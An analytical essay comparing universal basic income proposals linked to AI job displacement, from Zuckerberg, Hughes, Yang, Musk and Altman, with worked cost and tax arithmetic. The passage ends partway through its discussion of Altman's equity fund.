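# Technology executives, Andrew Yang and universal basic income as an answer to AI

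## What is a universal basic income, and what did Mark Zuckerberg and Chris Hughes propose?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every adult, regardless of income or employment. Political thinkers have discussed versions of it for more than two centuries. Since 2017 it has gained new supporters, several of them American technology executives, who expect artificial intelligence and robots to take over a large share of paid work. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook (now Meta), spoke in favor of the idea in May 2017. Chris Hughes, his co-founder, published a plan for cash payments the following year. The entrepreneur Andrew Yang then ran for president on a payment of $1,000 a month, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, now talks of a "universal high income". Press coverage tends to call all of these proposals UBI, although Hughes said explicitly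 that his plan was something else.

### UBI and its neighbors

A UBI has five defining features. It is paid in cash, so people can spend it on anything, and it comes regularly, usually every month. Each person gets their own payment, so a couple gets two. Everybody gets it, including the rich, and nobody has to work or look for work to keep it. Mureithi (2026) shortens this to "a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone" in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association that promotes UBI.

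Guaranteed income is a looser term for regular cash without spending rules, which the payer may limit to some people, such as those on low incomes. A negative income tax pays the most to people with no income and less as they earn more. The earned income tax credit (EITC), which Congress created in the 1970s, tops up the earnings of low-paid American workers and pays nothing to people without earnings. Hartley and Garfinkel (2020), in *Comparing Recent Income Maintenance Proposals*, describe it as similar to a negative income tax with a work condition attached. In 2018 the federal government paid about $63 billion through the EITC to 25 million workers and their families, roughly $2,500 each, according to Wartzman (2019), in *Facebook cofounder Chris Hughes has a $2.5 trillion plan*.

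### Why the gross cost misleads

A UBI looks far more expensive than a negative income tax, but much of the difference is in the accounting. Suppose the government pays every adult $12,000 a year and taxes all earnings at 50%. Someone who earns $10,000 pays $5,000 in tax, receives $12,000 and ends the year with $17,000. Under a negative income tax, suppose the government guarantees $12,000 to people with no income and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar they earn. The same person receives $7,000 and also ends the year with $17,000.

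The payment under the second scheme runs out at earnings of $24,000. If the government taxes every dollar above that at 50%, the two schemes match all the way up. Here they are in a country of three people:

| Earnings | UBI received | Tax under UBI | Negative income tax received | Tax under negative income tax | Final income, both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
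| $10,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $0 | $17,000 |
| $62,000 | $12,000 | $31,000 | $0 | $19,000 | $43,000 |
| Total | $36,000 | $36,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 | $72,000 |

The UBI costs $36,000 gross and the negative income tax costs $19,000, but each person ends up with the same income under either policy. In both cases, the top earner pays a net $19,000, which goes to the other two.

The same point holds in real tax systems, which are more complicated. Hartley and Garfinkel used American survey data to model a payment of $250 a month per adult, financed by a proportional rise in federal income tax. They modeled it once as a UBI and three times as a payment that shrinks with income. The poorest tenth of families fared about the same in all four versions. When the payment began to shrink only at $60,000, the results resembled those of the UBI, but the total to finance was smaller. When it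 began to shrink at $15,000, as food stamps do, families in the middle received much less, or paid the tax and received nothing. So the income at which a payment starts to shrink and how fast it shrinks matter more to a household than the scheme's name.

In *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, a blog post against UBI, Rajan (2026) quotes a gross cost estimate from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank. Paying $10,000 a year to more than 300 million Americans would cost over $3 trillion, close to all the tax the federal government collected when the center did the calculation. The arithmetic is right, but the total includes money that recipients would return in tax, so it overstates how much would move from one group to another. Supporters still can't dismiss the figure, because the government would have to collect that tax, and in both of the schemes above a person on $10,000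 keeps only half of each extra dollar earned.

### From AI to cash

The technology executives share the view that AI and robots will do more of the work, so employers will need fewer people. Most people live on wages, they argue, and will need another source of income if those wages stop. Mureithi adds, as does the futurist Martin Ford, that households without wages stop spending, so businesses lose customers even while they can produce more than ever. The first step, that AI and robots will reduce the need for workers, is a forecast that economists dispute. Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't settle how large the payment should be, who should get it or who should pay, and the proposals differ on these questions.

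Older arguments for such payments were mostly unrelated to automation. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that landowners owed everyone else a share of the land's value. In the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman supported an income guarantee in the form of a negative income tax, and the civil rights leader Martin Luther King supported one as a remedy for poverty and racial injustice.

### Zuckerberg's two remarks

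Zuckerberg spoke to Harvard's graduating class on May 25, 2017. The written text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Commencement address at Harvard* (2017), is mostly about purpose, with one sentence on UBI. He said that technology was eliminating many jobs, and that his generation would see machines such as driverless vehicles replace "tens of millions of jobs". At that point in the speech, he responded by proposing big public projects, such as installing solar panels, curing diseases and putting voting online.

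Zuckerberg raised UBI later in the speech, in a passage about equality. He said he knew many people who had never pursued their dreams because they had nothing to fall back on if they failed. Society should therefore explore ideas like UBI "to give everyone a cushion to try new things". Connecticut Public (2017) reported that in the hall he said "a cushion to try new ideas". He also called for affordable childcare, healthcare that doesn't depend on one employer, and education throughout life. His case for a basic income was an entrepreneur's, and it doesn't depend on whether computers take people's jobs.

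Zuckerberg told the graduates, "People like me should pay for it." He then went straight on to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization he had set up with his wife, Priscilla Chan, without mentioning a tax. The couple had pledged 99% of their Facebook shares, worth about $45 billion at the time. Divided among roughly 250 million American adults, that would be a single payment of about $180 each.

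In July he returned to the subject after a trip to Alaska. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from it, normally $1,000 or more per person. BIEN (2017) reprinted his Facebook post, in which he called the dividend a form of basic income. He liked that it was funded by natural resources rather than higher taxes, and that it came from "conservative principles of smaller government". Two journalists, Clio Chang in the *New Republic* and Sonia Sodha in *The Guardian*, worried that he saw a basic income chiefly as a way to cut other programs, which could leave poor Americans worse off. The post is also hard to reconcile with the speech, in which he said people like him would pay. Alaska's dividend goes to residents individually and without a work test, but it is small, since $1,000 a year is about $83 a month.

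Zuckerberg did not give an amount, name a tax or offer a plan in either place. He asked people to explore the idea. When Rajan collected technology executives' statements on UBI in November 2026, his quotation from Zuckerberg still came from the Harvard speech.

### Hughes's "Fair Shot"

Hughes did offer a plan. He was Zuckerberg's roommate at Harvard and became Facebook's first spokesman. He made about half a billion dollars for three years' work, which he attributes largely to luck. He joined the board of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people in East Africa, and in 2016 he co-founded the Economic Security Project, which researches cash payments in the United States and campaigns for them.

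Hughes (2018), in *A Fair Shot for All*, an excerpt from his book *Fair Shot*, proposes $500 a month for every adult who works and whose household makes less than $50,000 a year. He defines work broadly, to include raising a small child at home, caring for an aging parent and studying in college. The payment goes to each adult separately, because Hughes wants women and men to be free to leave a relationship or a job, but the income test applies to the household. Taken literally, that test would raise a working couple's income from $49,000 to $61,000 while giving nothing to a couple making $51,000. A workable law would have to phase out the payment as income rises.

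Hughes puts the cost at $290 billion a year, less than half of what the country was spending on defense. At $6,000 per recipient, that covers about 48 million adults, so the 90 million people he says the plan would help presumably include their children. He also expects it to lift 20 million people out of poverty. He would pay for it with a 50% tax rate on income above $250,000, the New Statesman reported. His claim that the payments would speed up economic growth is weaker. It comes from a study by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, which found that $500 a month would make the economy 7% larger over eight years. But the plan in that study was funded partly by government borrowing, which stimulates the economy in a way that a tax on the rich does not.

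The plan was to pay the money through the earned income tax credit (EITC). The tax authorities already know what people earn and send money to low-paid workers, so Congress could enlarge the credit and widen the definition of work without creating a new agency. The Economic Security Project also wanted to let people receive the money monthly, since the EITC is paid as one lump sum a year. But according to Wartzman, the tax authorities estimate that about 20% of eligible people don't claim the credit, often because they earn too little to owe tax and don't file a return.

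Automation plays a small part in Hughes's argument. In a talk at Chatham House, the London policy institute, in April 2018, he said of forecasts that robots would replace workers: "Massive dislocation, yes, wholesale destruction, I'm sceptical of." He was more troubled by the work people already had. He argued that a job used to bring steady hours, healthcare and a pension, whereas a coffee-shop worker might now get 20 hours one week and five the next. He said that 94% of the jobs created in the previous decade were part-time, contract, temporary or seasonal. That figure appears to come from a 2016 estimate by the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who concluded in 2019 that the growth of such work had been much smaller. Hughes also pointed to inequality, blaming globalization, the growth of finance and rapid technological change for making a few people like himself very rich while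 most Americans could not find $400 in an emergency.

Hughes stopped short of a UBI partly for political reasons. He and his co-founders first considered a UBI of about $1,000 a month, but decided that Washington would not pass it soon, especially while the Trump administration was trying to attach work requirements to food stamps and Medicaid. One co-founder, Dorian Warren, admitted to Wartzman that some UBI supporters now saw the group as "moderate sellouts". Hughes also thinks work is good for people, and he regarded the $500 as a supplement to wages. If jobs did disappear on a large scale, he said in London, the country would at least have made a "down payment" on a UBI.

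The work condition is the weakest part of the plan. In his review *Economic Security for All*, Lewis, a professor of social work who has long supported UBI, points out that Hughes at times extends "work" to community service, religious service and art. Lewis then asks whether the players on a famous outdoor basketball court in Manhattan, who draw large crowds and charge nothing, contribute to their community. If they do, it is hard to say who doesn't, and the condition only creates paperwork. If they don't, some official has to decide who qualifies. Hughes himself told the Chatham House audience that he was "very suspicious of paternalism" and that tying payments to good behavior went against his values. He had an answer for people who care for relatives or study, but not for an adult who does neither and can't find a job.

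### Three people, two plans

The gap shows up clearly in individual cases. Suppose that each of these people lives alone:

| Person | Hughes's 2018 plan, per year | UBI of $1,000 a month, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Former truck driver, no job and no earnings | $0, or $6,000 if he studies or cares for a relative | $12,000 |
| Care worker on $28,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Engineer on $180,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

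The AI argument is about people like the driver, but Hughes's plan would give him nothing until he enrolled in a course or began caring for a relative. Hughes had people like the care worker in mind, but even she would lose the $6,000 if she moved in with a partner who earned $30,000, because their household income would exceed the limit. She would keep a UBI. The engineer earns too much to receive Hughes's payment and too little to pay the tax he proposed. Under a UBI she would get the full $12,000, and whether she came out ahead would depend on the tax that financed it.

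Hughes's later proposal was closer to the right-hand column. In May 2020, early in the pandemic, he called for a permanent $1,000 a month per adult and $500 per child in *Why Americans Need a Guaranteed Income*, published in The New York Times. He described a growing consensus for paying families with incomes under $100,000, and he mentioned no work condition. On those terms the driver would receive $12,000 a year. His reasons had not changed. He wrote that the case for the policy "isn't technological progress" but the insecurity and injustice of the existing economy.

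Hughes still chairs the Economic Security Project, and in 2023 he published a paper on direct cash payments in the next recession. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) shows that most of his recent work is on central banks, housing finance and the way governments shape markets. In PBS's *Chris Hughes* (2025), an interview from June of that year, he named the cost of housing, groceries and care when asked what he would do first for the economy. He also said that his main worry about AI was catastrophic risk, such as its use in weapons or by hackers.

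## How would Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend work, and could it be paid for?

Unlike Hughes, Andrew Yang built his whole case on automation. He had run a test-preparation company and then founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that placed graduates in startups in cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. In April 2018, while running for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, he published *The War on Normal People*. The book argues that machines are pushing ordinary Americans out of work and that the government should pay them $1,000 a month. His campaign called the payment the Freedom Dividend.

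### The argument of *The War on Normal People*

Yang calls the loss of jobs to automation the Great Displacement and dates its start to about 2000. He told an interviewer for Carnegie Council (2018), a New York ethics institute, that robots had been displacing factory workers since then. His campaign put the number of displaced workers at four million. Economists still disagree about how many factory jobs were lost to automation and how many to imports from China.

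Yang then extends the argument from factories to the rest of the economy. He picks out five large groups of jobs: office and administrative work (including call centers), retail, food service, trucking and other transport, and manufacturing. Together they employed nearly half of American workers, and much of the work is routine. At a town hall in April 2019, he said the loss of trucking jobs would be the most disastrous (The Washington Times, 2019). His campaign counted 3.5 million truck drivers, 94% of them men. It also counted 12 million people who serve them in truck stops and motels, which can't be right, since all the country's hotels, restaurants and bars employed about 14 million.

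Yang doesn't think employers can choose not to automate. Suppose the owner of a trucking company would rather keep its drivers. If a rival switches to self-driving trucks and cuts its prices, the owner has to do the same or lose customers. By this argument, appeals to corporate conscience won't stop automation, even if every owner is decent.

The usual answer to job losses is retraining, which Yang argues against by citing the record of past programs. Yang2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, the campaign's own account of the plan, cites a federal program for displaced factory workers in which only 37% ended up working in the field they had trained for. In a Michigan program, a third of participants were unemployed afterwards, compared with 40% of similar workers who had not enrolled. These figures are discouraging, but they don't show that retraining fails, because the Michigan participants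 did somewhat better than the others, and someone who trains as a welder and finds work as an electrician still has a job. Yang's practical objections are stronger. Many displaced workers are middle-aged and in poor health, employers prefer younger people, and the new job may disappear before the course ends.

The campaign forecast that a third of American workers could lose their jobs to new technology within 12 years, by about 2030, and that new jobs would not appear fast enough to replace them. The campaign page first calls these workers "at risk", but further down it says that they will lose their jobs. It credits the prediction to "the smartest people in the world" without naming them. In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, had estimated that up to a third of American workers might have to change occupations by 2030 if automation came quickly. But McKinsey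 thought that enough new jobs could appear to make up for the losses.

In the book, Yang proposes more than cash payments. Under what he calls "human capitalism", the government would judge the economy more by measures such as health, median income and children's prospects, and less by GDP and stock prices. He also wanted to reward useful work that the market doesn't pay for. Inverse's *This Presidential Hopeful Wants to Save America From an A.I. Takeover* describes his "digital social credits", a second currency that people would earn by volunteering at a shelter or coaching Little League.

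### Who would get the $1,000

The Freedom Dividend was a UBI for every US citizen over 18. Yang's book had limited it to people aged 18 to 64, and according to Inverse, people who had not finished high school would have had to wait until they were 20. The campaign later dropped both limits. Including the roughly 50 million citizens over 64 adds about $600 billion a year to the gross cost.

People who already receive certain benefits would have to choose between those benefits and the cash. The campaign's page, together with a list by Santens, a writer who campaigns for UBI, gives these rules:

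| Benefits people would give up for the $1,000 | Benefits they would keep on top of it |
|---|---|
| Food stamps (SNAP) | Social Security retirement benefits |
| Cash welfare for poor families (TANF) | Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) |
| Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for poor people who are elderly or disabled | Veterans' disability payments |
| Food aid for pregnant women and small children (WIC) | Unemployment insurance and housing assistance |

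The campaign said it exempted Social Security because workers had paid into it all their lives, so the money was already theirs. Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, would also continue.

A single mother who gets $700 a month in food stamps and cash welfare would gain $300 by switching to the Freedom Dividend. Someone who gets $1,100 would keep the existing benefits and gain nothing. Yang told Fortune (2019) that such a person could say "no thanks", and that the family would still benefit once a child turned 18. He also pointed out that the choice lowers the plan's cost, because the government pays only the difference when people switch. Critics on the left objected that these savings come at the expense of the poorest.

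The payment would be the same everywhere. PolitiFact noted in August 2019 that four adults sharing a home in a cheap area could pool $48,000 a year, while a single person in an expensive city would have $12,000. The campaign answered that adjusting the payment for local prices would require more bureaucracy, and that a flat payment would help people move to cheaper places.

### Why a value-added tax?

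Yang's main source of money was a value-added tax (VAT) of 10%, about half the average European rate. Each firm charges the tax on what it sells, subtracts the tax it has paid on what it bought, and hands the difference to the government. Here is how that works for a table:

| Firm | Price before tax | VAT it charges | VAT it paid on purchases | VAT it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | $200 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
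| Furniture maker | $500 | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| Shop | $800 | $80 | $50 | $30 |
| Total | | | | $80 |

The government collects $80, or 10% of the final price. If the furniture maker replaces its carpenters with robots, the government loses the income and payroll tax on their wages. But the firm still buys wood for $200 and sells the table for $500, so it still pays $30 in VAT. That is what Yang meant when he said that you can't collect income tax from robots or software. The government can tax any extra profit the robots' owner makes, but Yang2020's *Value-Added Tax* argues that big companies are too good at moving profits abroad. A firm can't escape a VAT that way, because the tax applies where it sells.

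The VAT is a tax on what people consume, however it is made, rather than a tax on robots. Under the usual design, the furniture maker could also subtract the VAT it paid on its robots. Economists usually expect a broad VAT to raise prices by most or all of the tax, so Yang's plan would take much of the money from shoppers, including people with modest incomes. The campaign, however, promised that large technology companies would finally pay their share and that only a fraction of the tax would reach consumers.

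Most of them would still come out ahead. If firms pass on the whole tax, a person has to buy $120,000 worth of taxed goods in a year before the VAT reaches $12,000 and cancels the dividend. Someone who buys $30,000 worth pays $3,000 and is $9,000 better off. Yang also wanted to exempt staples such as groceries and clothing, or tax them at a lower rate, which would help people who spend most of their income on them.

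The $120,000 break-even point applies only to people who receive the full $12,000 as new money. The single mother who gives up $700 a month in benefits gains $3,600 a year, so her break-even point is $36,000. A person who keeps the old benefits gets no dividend and loses a little on every taxed purchase, unless the benefits rise with prices.

### The $1.5 trillion gap

The campaign expected to pay for the dividend from existing benefits, the VAT, economic growth and several smaller taxes. The smaller taxes were a levy on financial transactions, a carbon fee, higher taxes on investment gains, and Social Security tax on high earners' full wages. In 2019 Pomerleau, in *Does Andrew Yang’s “Freedom Dividend” Proposal Add Up?*, tested these claims for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favors simpler and lower taxes. The two sets of figures, in billions of dollars a year,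 compare as follows:

| | Campaign | Tax Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% VAT | 800 | 952 |
| Other new taxes | "the remaining balance" | 339 |
| Savings on existing benefits | 500–600 | 151 |
| Savings on healthcare, prisons and homelessness | 100–200 or more | not counted |
| Revenue from economic growth | 800–900 | −124 |
| Total | enough to cover the cost | 1,318 |
| Cost of the dividend | not stated | 2,800 |
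| Shortfall | none | 1,482 |

The Freedom Dividend would pay about 236 million adult citizens $12,000 a year each. New taxes would bring in $1,291 billion a year, and other items would add a net $27 billion. The government would have to borrow the rest, about $1.5 trillion a year, which is more than half the cost.

Pomerleau estimated that the VAT would raise $952 billion, more than the campaign did. He assumed a very broad tax with no exemption for groceries or clothing, so Yang's actual version would probably raise less. The gap comes mostly from two other rows, growth and existing benefits.

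The campaign seems to have counted all the money the government spends on "welfare programs, food stamps, disability and the like". But under its own rules, people on disability insurance would keep their benefits and get the dividend too, so the government would save nothing on them. The programs people would have to give up are much smaller. The largest, food stamps and SSI, each cost around $60 billion a year at the time. The $151 billion estimate from the UBI Center, a think tank that studies basic income, is far more plausible than the campaign's figure.

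Pomerleau calculated that the new taxes would take an average of 8.6 cents more from each additional dollar of wages. He estimated that people would therefore work less, making the economy 3% smaller and costing the government $124 billion a year. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on how strongly people respond to taxes, but the shortfall would be almost $1.4 trillion even if the taxes had no effect on work. The UBI Center, which has no reason to make a basic income look unaffordable, found a deficit of similar size in its own analysis of Yang's plan.

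Pomerleau also worked out a version that roughly balances. It pays $750 a month and needs a VAT of 22%, slightly above the European average. At that rate, the tax cancels out the $9,000 annual payment once a person buys about $41,000 worth of taxed goods in a year, a much lower break-even point than the campaign's. Many middle-class people would therefore pay more in VAT than they received. The government could afford a basic income of this kind, but the payment would be smaller and the tax higher than Yang proposed to voters.

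### Would the dividend make the economy grow?

The campaign needed $800–900 billion a year from growth, as much as it expected from the VAT. It said the dividend would permanently enlarge the economy by 12.56% to 13.10%, or about $2.5 trillion by 2025. These numbers come from the same 2017 Roosevelt Institute study that Hughes used. In that study, the economy is about 12% larger after eight years and growth then returns to normal, but the campaign wrote at one point on its page that the economy would grow "by 12 percent continuously".

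The study got this result by assuming that the government borrowed all the money and paid it on top of existing benefits. People would then spend more, and businesses would hire more workers to meet the demand. When the researchers assumed that taxes on households funded the payments instead, their basic model showed no effect on growth, because the taxes took as much from households as the payments gave them. When they accounted for poor households spending more of each extra dollar than rich ones, the model again showed growth, but less than with borrowed money.

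Yang proposed to pay for the dividend with taxes and by replacing some benefits, so he could not claim the 12.56% growth. When asked about inflation, his campaign itself relied on tax funding, replying that the dividend would hardly change the money supply because a VAT would pay for it. The campaign can't claim both the growth that comes from borrowing and the price stability it expected from taxes. In 2019 the Roosevelt Institute said that it had not studied Yang's plan.

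Even an extra $2.5 trillion of output would not produce $800–900 billion in revenue. To raise that much, the government would have to collect about a third of the extra output, but federal taxes came to only about 16% of the economy in 2019. All of Yang's new taxes together would raise that share to roughly 22%, which would yield about $560 billion.

The study's result also depends on the assumptions that people don't work less when they receive the cash and that higher taxes don't change what households do. A third assumption is that the economy has idle workers and machines, so that extra spending raises production and not just prices. That was reasonable after the long slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but harder to defend in 2019, when unemployment was at its lowest for about 50 years.

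The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, came to the opposite conclusion in 2018. It estimated that paying every adult $500 a month with borrowed money would make the economy about 9% smaller by 2032. In its model, people work less when they have another source of income, and government borrowing absorbs savings that would otherwise fund new factories and equipment. This estimate doesn't test the Freedom Dividend either, since Yang planned to raise taxes and pay twice as much. But Penn Wharton's approach is more suitable for a permanent program in an economy near full employment. It is safest to leave extra revenue from growth out of the budget.

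### What Yang has proposed since 2020

Yang left the presidential race in February 2020 and ran for mayor of New York City the next year. He proposed a guaranteed income for the city's poorest 500,000 adults, at a cost of $1 billion a year. That averages $2,000 each, or about $167 a month, a sixth of the Freedom Dividend. The plan was neither universal nor enough to live on, but a city can't tax or borrow like a national government. Yang lost the Democratic primary in June. That October he was still arguing for $1,000 a month for every adult, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) shows.

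By March 2026 Yang was talking about a different tax. *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'* (Angelo, 2026) reports an interview on the business channel CNBC in which he said that the government should stop taxing work and start taxing AI. He argued that governments generally tax things they want less of, and that the country now needs to preserve every job it can. In *Tax the Bots*, a blog post about the interview, Yang supports a "token tax" of 3% on AI companies' revenue, which he writes could help pay for a UBI. He credits the idea for the tax to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

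A 3% token tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, or about $13 a year for each adult citizen. To cover the $2.8 trillion cost of the Freedom Dividend in Yang's 2020 plan, AI companies would need revenue of $93 trillion, roughly three times the output of the American economy. Ending taxes on labor would increase the shortfall, because individual income taxes brought in $2.6 trillion in 2025, according to Angelo, and much of that came from wages. A token tax could pay for a modest program, and its yield would rise as the industry grew, but it could not replace the income tax and fund a UBI as well.

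Yang's two aims for the tax also conflict. If the tax is high enough to make companies keep their workers, those companies will buy less AI and the tax will raise less money. At 3% it would probably save few jobs. Angelo describes a hotel whose owner could replace a housekeeper costing $28 an hour with a robot costing $2, and a small tax on the robot would hardly affect that decision.

In June 2026, an opinion article in Fortune opposed any special tax on AI. It argued that predictions of mass unemployment were still speculation, and that good taxes have a broad base and don't penalize investment. By those two standards, Yang's VAT was better than a special tax on AI. It would also have collected money from goods and services made with AI, whichever company supplied the software.

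In August 2026, Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* reported a new proposal from Yang of $15,000 for families. If each family received that amount every year, a single parent would get $3,000 a year more than under the Freedom Dividend, while a couple would get $9,000 less. If it were a single payment, it would equal 15 months of the Freedom Dividend for one adult.

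## What do Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies propose now?

Elon Musk endorsed Yang in August 2019, but he has never published a plan that specifies a payment amount, a tax to fund it or the benefits it would replace. He has given his views in interviews and posts on X, and they have changed a good deal since 2017. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have set out their ideas in essays.

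### What Musk has said since 2017

In February 2017 Musk told a conference in Dubai that there would be fewer and fewer jobs a robot couldn't do better, and that "some kind of universal basic income is going to be necessary". BIEN (2017) reprinted the remarks. He stressed that this was a prediction: "These are not things I wish will happen". He expected almost everything to become very cheap and thought finding meaning without a job would be a much harder problem than income.

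In November 2023, Musk promised more than a basic income, telling Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, at a London event, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reports that he also predicted a point "where no job is needed". He called AI an equalizer because everyone would have access to it. He still worried about how people would find meaning, but he now thought computers taking over most jobs was "probably a good thing".

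Musk had put dates on his forecast by February 2026, when *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) was published. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and that there will be no poverty "and so no need to save money". If Musk is right, people who save anyway will lose little, but if he is wrong, or 20 years early, people who stop saving will be poor in old age.

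On April 17, 2026, Musk wrote on X that the best answer to unemployment caused by AI was "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". It isn't clear who would get the checks. The Washington Times (2026) took him to mean Americans whose jobs AI had displaced, while eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* describes payments to every citizen. In June he added that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people".

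Musk sounded calmer about jobs when he spoke to reporters beside President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. He said the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income, and that robots would give everyone better medical care than they get now. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, reports that a journalist called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs had always changed, and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand.

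The example of the bank clerks doesn't support a universal high income. When banks stopped needing people to do sums, other employers hired them, and they kept living on wages. If AI has the same effect, most people won't need a check. The clerks are a poor precedent for a future in which no job is needed. In *Elon Musk*, Hilotin understood Musk to mean that demand for workers could stay strong during the transition. Jobs could change first and disappear later, but Musk didn't say when they would start to disappear.

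### Abundance doesn't share itself

Musk conflates a forecast that machines will produce far more than people do today, a forecast that everyone will share in the results, and a policy of government checks. He often talks as though abundance guaranteed that everyone would share in it, but it doesn't. If robots cut the price of a car from $40,000 to $4,000, anyone with a wage or a stake in the robot company gains, but someone who has lost their wage and owns nothing can't buy the car at either price. Access to the technology doesn't help much either, since a translator can lose her clients because they have the same AI she does.

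The problem already exists in healthcare, Musk's own example. Stanciuc points out that Americans spend almost twice as much per person on healthcare as people in comparable rich countries, yet 26.7 million Americans were uninsured for all of last year.

Altman and Amodei also expect abundance, but neither expects it to spread by itself. Altman (2021) warned that unless policy changed, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

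Government checks would distribute the abundance Musk forecasts, so his policy makes sense if his forecast is right. But ending poverty would then depend on Congress passing a law that nobody has drafted, which makes it odd to tell people not to save.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist, who has defended UBI for decades, calls universal high income "little more than a rebranding" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. A UBI is "basic" because it forms a base under whatever else people earn, however high that base is. Widerquist is right if the checks go to everyone, but if they go only to people who have lost their jobs, Musk is proposing generous unemployment insurance.

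### Would the checks cause inflation?

In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, Musk says the checks won't cause inflation because AI and robots will increase output by far more than the money supply grows. This can work in principle. If people spend 50% more and firms produce 50% more of what they want, prices needn't change. If firms produce only 20% more, prices rise by about 25%. To avoid inflation, the extra output has to arrive as early as the checks do and consist of things people want to buy.

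Housing is the difficult case. Suppose that households spend $30 of every $100 on housing and $70 on things robots can make. The checks double everyone's spending, people divide it as before, and the number of homes stays the same. Rents then double, raising the cost of the same housing from $30 to $60. For the original basket to still cost $100, the cost of the other goods in it must fall from $70 to $40. Since people are also spending twice as much on those goods, robots must produce three and a half times as many of them. Average prices are then stable, but the cost of living still rises 29% for a tenant who used to spend half her budget on rent.

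The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because robots could build more and taller homes. But they can't make more land in the middle of San Francisco, where local rules often forbid building anyway. According to eWeek, when users asked Musk how everyone could afford luxuries, he replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". Most people can't have one, however much the economy produces, because a penthouse has to be above other people's apartments.

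In his June post, Musk went further and predicted that the country would "desperately be fighting deflation", a general fall in prices. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* notes that most economists who expect AI to push costs down foresee slower inflation instead. The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year. If output grew by 10% in a year and total spending stayed flat, prices would fall by about 9%, as Musk fears. The government could prevent that by creating $3.2 trillion and sending it to the country's 236 million adults, about $13,600 each. At the usual growth rate of around 2%, each adult would get about $2,700. Both figures are generous, since wages and profits would probably grow too, and the government could then create less money before prices rose. Newly created money could therefore pay for a basic income in a spectacular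 boom, but the income would not be high.

Widerquist reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. He calls Musk's no-inflation forecast possible but "wishful thinking". He says a government couldn't rely on it year after year and would eventually have to tax richer people so that they spend less.

### What a high income would cost

Musk has not named an amount. Checks of $60,000 a year, close to what a typical full-time American worker earns, would cost about $14 trillion a year, using the same 2019 count of 236 million adult citizens as for the Freedom Dividend. That is 44% of everything the country produces, about two and a half times what the federal government collects, and nearly double the federal budget, which is about $7.4 trillion according to figures in the Cato Institute's *Debatable*. As with any UBI, the net cost would be lower.

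Growth changes the picture:

| Size of the economy | $60,000 checks as a share of output | Years to get there at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's ($32 trillion) | 44% | – | – |
| Twice as large | 22% | 35 | 7 |
| Ten times as large | 4% | 116 | 24 |

Musk expects output to rise by "several orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. If it rose even tenfold, the country could easily afford the checks. But a tenfold rise within 20 years would require the economy to grow by about 12% a year.

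Besides, $60,000 would no longer be a high income in that economy, where average output per adult would be about $1.4 million. Someone living on the check could buy plenty of robot-made goods but would be outbid for a house near the sea. If the government raised the checks as fast as the economy grew, they would still cost 44% of output.

Musk hasn't said who would pay. The Miami Herald article found no dollar figure or funding plan in his statements. He has promised only one contribution of his own, SpaceX shares for American children, which Rajan dismisses as far too small to make anyone wealthy.

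### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman, who helped fund a large trial of monthly cash payments, now prefers to give people a share of what AI earns. The idea goes back to his 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to computer chips doubling in power for the same price about every two years. Altman imagined the cost of food, education and housing falling in a similar way, and he proposed an American Equity Fund to spread the gains. Each year, large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual payout, partly in dollars and partly in shares.

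Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double within ten years, to a combined $160 trillion. The tax would lower these values by 15%, to $136 trillion. A levy of 2.5% would then raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. That is slightly more than the Freedom Dividend, but without the doubling, the payout at 2021 values would have been only $6,800. Altman also wanted the full rates to apply only after the economy had grown by 50%, which had previously taken 13 years.

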